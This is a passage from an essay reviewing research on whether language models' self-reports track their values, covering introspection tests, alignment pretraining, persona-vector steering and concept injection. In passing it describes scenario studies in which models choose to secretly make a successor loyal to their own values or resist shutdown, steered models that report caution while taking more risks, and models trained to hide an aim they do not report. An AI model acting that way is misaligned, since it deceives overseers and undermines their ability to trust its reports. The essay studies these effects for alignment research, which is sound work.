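The low figures in the third row show that the models weren't just guessing what most people would want. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), which is sceptical about many claims of this kind, calls this the most carefully controlled positive result so far.

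For the last row, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The models couldn't have copied those answers, so they must have had information about their preferences that was missing from their first reports. The training also improved their reports about 100 new characters, for whom the researchers had instilled no preferences and the models relied on their ordinary assumptions. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because those preferences weren't random and common sense could help the models guess them.

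The reports still left out so much that the preferences helped predict choices even when the reports were known. GPT-4o's choices had a correlation of 0.84 with its instilled preferences and 0.54 with its reports. A defender of the belief-only claim can answer that the reports were a noisy measure of what the model believed, and their improvement after training gives this some support.

These preferences may also not be the model's own values. A model that picks condos for Macbeth may have learned Macbeth's tastes the way an estate agent learns a client's. An estate agent can describe those tastes and act on them without sharing them.

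### Does the preference produce the report?

Even if a model reports a new preference accurately, the preference may not have produced the report. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that the training could have produced both separately:

```
What the result suggests:   training → preference → report
Causal bypassing:           training → preference
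                            training → report
```

This is the same difficulty as with Ruth's upbringing, which might have made her fair and also made her believe that she was. Betley and colleagues acknowledged that the report and the tendency might be "two different effects of the same training data". Morris and Plunkett compare this with someone who correctly says that he judges how common things are by how easily examples come to mind. He may have noticed himself doing it, or he may have read in a book that everyone does.

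Whether a model's report of a preference depends on that preference matters in unfamiliar situations. A model that has only learned the sentence "I am risk-seeking" may keep producing it after its behaviour has changed, whereas a report that depends on the preference should change along with it.

Fine-tuning makes an AI system's values hard to separate from its beliefs about them. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), other researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow habit often amounts to adding one constant pattern to its internal activity, and that adding such a pattern can be enough to make the model report the habit. For example, the pattern might push the model towards risky choices and, separately, towards describing itself with words like "bold".

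In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for the connection inside the model. They repeated the experiment with the Qwen3 family of open models, whose internals anyone can examine, and saved copies of the largest one during training. They never trained it to report its preferences.

| | Earlier copy | Later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between instilled preferences and choices | 0.82 | 0.92 |
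| Correlation between choices and reports | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The choices matched the new preferences well before the reports did. This is a problem for the belief-only claim, because the earlier copy was already acting on preferences that it mostly couldn't state. In smaller models, the reports never caught up with the choices. Two of these models chose very consistently with their instilled preferences, but their reports were negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers can't yet explain.

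However, the gap largely disappeared when the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before it answered. The defender could say that the model had the belief all along and needed time to retrieve it. But the model might instead have imagined a few choices, seen which option it would pick, and inferred its preferences from that. It would then be learning about itself the way Bem thought people do, and its preferences would be affecting its imagined choices before it had any belief about those preferences.

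Atkinson and colleagues then asked what had changed between the two copies. A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and the largest model has 64. The researchers removed the effects of fine-tuning layer by layer and found that the preferences sat about five or six layers earlier in the later copy than in the other. They suspect that a model can describe a preference only if it is available early enough for the parts that produce such descriptions to use it. A further experiment fits this idea: a 40-layer model reported its preferences poorly when the researchers fine-tuned all its layers, but much better when they fine-tuned only the first 10, 15 or 20.

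They also compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair made good choices for the same character, but only one produced accurate reports. The researchers scored how much each part of the fine-tuning contributed to choices and to reports, and measured how similar the two sets of scores were. The average similarity was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for those with inaccurate ones. When the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task, the models with accurate reports also recovered much more of their performance on the other task than the models with inaccurate reports did.

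This is some of the best evidence that a model's report can depend on the preference it describes, and not just on the same training. But the structure it suggests is a fork:

```
stored preference  →  choice
stored preference  →  report
```

These results don't suggest that the choice depends on a belief about the preference. The inaccurate reporters made good choices with much less overlap between the two tasks. That is hard to explain if, as the defender might say, the shared part *is* the belief, perhaps something like "Macbeth likes high ceilings", and produces both the choice and the report. However, the evidence concerns groups of models. Some accurate reporters had low similarity scores and may have been right about their preferences for some other reason.

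### From descriptions of AI to behaviour

Ruth's parents might have made her fair by telling her that she was. Something similar can happen to language models, because the text they learn from contains a lot about AI, including stories about machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small model from scratch, changing only the training text about AI. They then gave each version thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the system's own values. The researchers call choices like the second "misaligned". For about two-thirds of the scenarios, they had written documents in which AI systems faced similar situations. These documents made up about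 1 per cent of the training text for two of the versions. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Scenarios with related documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| The same, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| The same, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

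Training on documents about well-behaved AI greatly reduced how often a model chose misaligned actions, even in scenarios that none of the documents covered. The reduction persisted after the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on these documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary version. Documents about misaligned AI had a smaller and less consistent effect. After the further training, the version trained on them chose misaligned actions *less* often than the ordinary version did.

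These results look like the tidy schoolchildren over again, with a description coming first and the behaviour following. But the documents could have changed a belief, a value or both:

```
Belief:   documents → "AI assistants accept being shut down" → choice
Value:    documents → a preference for accepting shutdown    → choice
```

The experiment can't distinguish a change in a model's values from a change in its beliefs about them. Tice and colleagues describe their scenarios as measuring how a model predicts an "AI assistant" will behave, and someone could predict that correctly without caring about the outcome. The documents also explained why each AI system had rejected the other option, so they contained arguments as well as descriptions. Choosing between two written actions is also not very different from reporting what one would do, and the models were too small to test on longer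 tasks.

If the effect does work through a belief, that belief is about AI assistants in general. It would be a belief about the model's own values only if the model also applied the description to itself. The model may do this easily, given how generic models' reports about themselves are, but Tice and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

Later studies have trained larger models on documents about the values their developers want them to have. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, found that training on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's written account of the model's intended character, improved behaviour in kinds of tasks that the training hadn't covered. Some of the improvement remained after later training by reward.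 A group at OpenAI found that such effects tended to disappear when models were trained to reason.

### Same description, different choices

Baines and colleagues ran their own experiments in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can follow a charter, which shares work fairly among qualified crews, or just pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models on a large collection of documents about clerks who follow the charter, or about clerks who save money, or on unrelated text. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price pointed to the same crew. Finally, they tested the models on cases where the two conflicted. These are the results for the largest model:

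| Documents | Fine-tuning examples | Followed the charter | Picked the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Charter and price agree in all | 90% | 7% |
| Saving money | Charter and price agree in all | 5% | 92% |
| Unrelated | Charter and price agree in all | 37% | 55% |
| Charter | In 2% they conflict, and the cheapest crew wins | 13% | 82% |

The first three rows show that descriptions of how AI clerks behave can determine how a model acts when its examples are ambiguous. In the last row, 164 examples were enough to undo the effect.

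This result is relevant because the model's account of itself hardly changed. When the researchers asked how it would pick a crew, the model with the 164 contrary examples listed the charter's criteria about as often as the model without them. It did about as well in a quiz on the charter and was about as likely to favour following rules over making money. It also applied the charter about as often to unrelated questions, such as how to choose between two equally qualified nurses.

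In a related experiment, the researchers trained a different model with rewards instead of fine-tuning examples and let it write out its reasoning. It often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

If a model's self-reports show what it believes about its values, these results count against the claim that values act only through such beliefs. The belief stayed the same, but the rate of following the charter fell from 90 to 13 per cent. However, the 164 training examples used the same task as the test, so they may have taught the model a habit for assigning crews without changing anything as general as a value. The researchers also trained only one copy of the model in most conditions, so some of the figures might differ in another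 run.

The charter experiments also help to show how much descriptions can affect a model without examples. In another version, the documents included all seven of the charter's clauses, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. The largest model followed the other two clauses 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for one trained on unrelated text. In a smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions of clerks who followed them. So descriptions had some effect, but part of the benefit seems to have come from examples in the documents.

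Training a model to describe itself can also change its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting that behaviour, but it also changed, so their new self-descriptions were partly out of date. Researchers may therefore find it hard to change only a model's beliefs about itself by fine-tuning.

### Steering a character trait

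A more direct method is to change a model's internal activity while it is producing an answer, which researchers call steering. Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed a version for character traits in *Persona vectors* (2025). As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The researchers collect the model's internal activity when it shows the trait and when it shows the opposite, and subtract one average from the other:

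```
direction for a trait  =  average activity with the trait  −  average activity with its opposite
```

Adding this direction to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

Steering can change a model's decisions as well as its words. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), adding a direction for altruism made a model sound more generous and act more generously in games about dividing money. Subtracting it worked less well, and strong subtraction led the model to offer *more* money. Very strong steering, whether by adding or subtracting, caused mismatches between the model's stated reasoning and its final choice.

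Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether steering changes a model's self-reports and behaviour together. They steered four open models while the models answered two questionnaires or played two games of chance. In one game, the player turns over cards to win points and loses if a bad card comes up; in the other, the player pumps up a balloon that may burst. The researchers found steering directions in several ways and counted how often each kind had a clearly larger effect than random directions.

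| Where the direction came from | Changed behaviour | Changed self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or broad personality types | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Weakly and inconsistently |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

One method in the top row, which follows Chen and colleagues' recipe, made models describe themselves as bolder or more cautious but didn't reliably change how many cards they turned over. The directions in the bottom row seemed to change both, but largely because the instructions included phrases about quantity, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". After the researchers removed such phrases, only about a third of the effect on behaviour remained.

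The researchers also combined a direction that changed behaviour with one that changed self-reports. When the two directions pointed the same way, reports and behaviour moved together 91 per cent of the time. When the researchers reversed the self-report direction, reports and behaviour moved opposite ways in 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model, so a model could report more caution while taking more risks.

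If the steered reports reflect real changes in belief, these results count against the belief-only claim in two ways. Under that claim, changing a belief about a value should change behaviour, but in these games it didn't. And if behaviour changes while the belief stays roughly the same, something other than the belief must be responsible.

But steering may change the words a model uses about itself without changing any belief. The directions taken from the models' own choices may also have little to do with a value. They kept only about 7 per cent of their effect when the researchers tried them on the other game. Someone who values risk would presumably take more risks in both the card game and the balloon game, so these directions may mostly push the models towards a larger number of cards.

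The results also differ from those of Betley and colleagues, whose models did describe themselves differently after training on risky choices. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may strengthen an otherwise weak connection between models' self-reports and their behaviour. If so, how closely a model's self-reports follow its values may depend on how it acquired those values.

### Can a model notice a change to its internal state?

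Steering can also avoid causal bypassing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted patterns for particular concepts into the activity of several Claude models. To find the pattern for text in capital letters, for instance, Lindsey subtracted the model's activity on ordinary text from its activity on text in capitals. Lindsey told the models that someone might insert a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one.

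The best models noticed the insertion and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time when the strength and layer were right. In one case, before Claude Opus 4.1 had written anything that could have given the concept away, it reported an inserted thought that seemed related to shouting. Morris and Plunkett originally thought this avoided the bypassing problem, because the inserted pattern was for capital letters and had nothing to do with the idea of an insertion.

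A reader of their essay then suggested that a model with an inserted concept might say it notices something because that gives it a chance to talk about the concept. Similarly, suppose someone bets a playwright that she can't work the word "aardvark" into her play. She might write a scene in which a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether he notices anything, and have the patient say yes so that he can mention an aardvark. Lindsey tried a new version of the question that invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it *hadn't* noticed anything, and got similar results. That makes the reader's explanation less likely, though the reader still thought more experiments were necessary.

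Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the choice blindness studies. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to write that. Normally the model said it was an accident. But if Lindsey inserted the pattern for bread into the model's activity earlier in the conversation, the model accepted the word as intended. So the model's report of its intention depended partly on its internal state, and Lindsey could make the report false by changing that state.

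These experiments show that an internal state can sometimes affect what a model reports about itself. But they tested concepts such as bread and capital letters rather than values, and even the best models missed most insertions, so we can learn little from them about whether a model would notice that someone had made it less honest.

### Changing the value while the belief stays the same

As with the managers, the key test of the belief-only claim is to change a value, hold the belief about it fixed and see whether behaviour changes. Suppose a model checks invoices for Ruth's firm and the value is honesty about mistakes. The experiment could go like this:

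1. **Change the value in one kind of task.** Researchers could fine-tune the model on examples of pointing out overcharges that clients haven't noticed.
2. **Keep its account of itself the same.** They could mix in conversations in which the model answers questions about its own honesty exactly as it did before.
3. **Check the belief in other ways.** They could ask the model to predict its own choices, let it reason before answering, and look for changes in the internal activity behind its reports.
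4. **Test behaviour in a different kind of task.** For example, they could see whether the model admits to an error in a computer program it has written.

The third step is necessary because researchers can train a model to pursue an aim it does not report. Training the model to keep giving its old answers might only teach it to hide that its belief has changed.

Baines and colleagues come closest to this experiment. Their result is better than the design above in one respect, because the model's account of itself stayed the same without training to preserve it. But they contradicted the charter with examples of assigning crews and then tested the model on the same task, so a new habit could explain the result as well as a new value could. They also relied on the model's statements in conversation as evidence of its beliefs.

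Other studies could help with the missing steps. Researchers might be able to combine directions, as Kocielnik and colleagues did, to cancel a change in self-reports while keeping a change in behaviour. They would first need a direction that affects more than one game. Atkinson and colleagues' comparison of the parts behind choices and reports could help with the third step. So far, though, it can only distinguish groups of models, and only for simple preferences about things like condos and washing machines.
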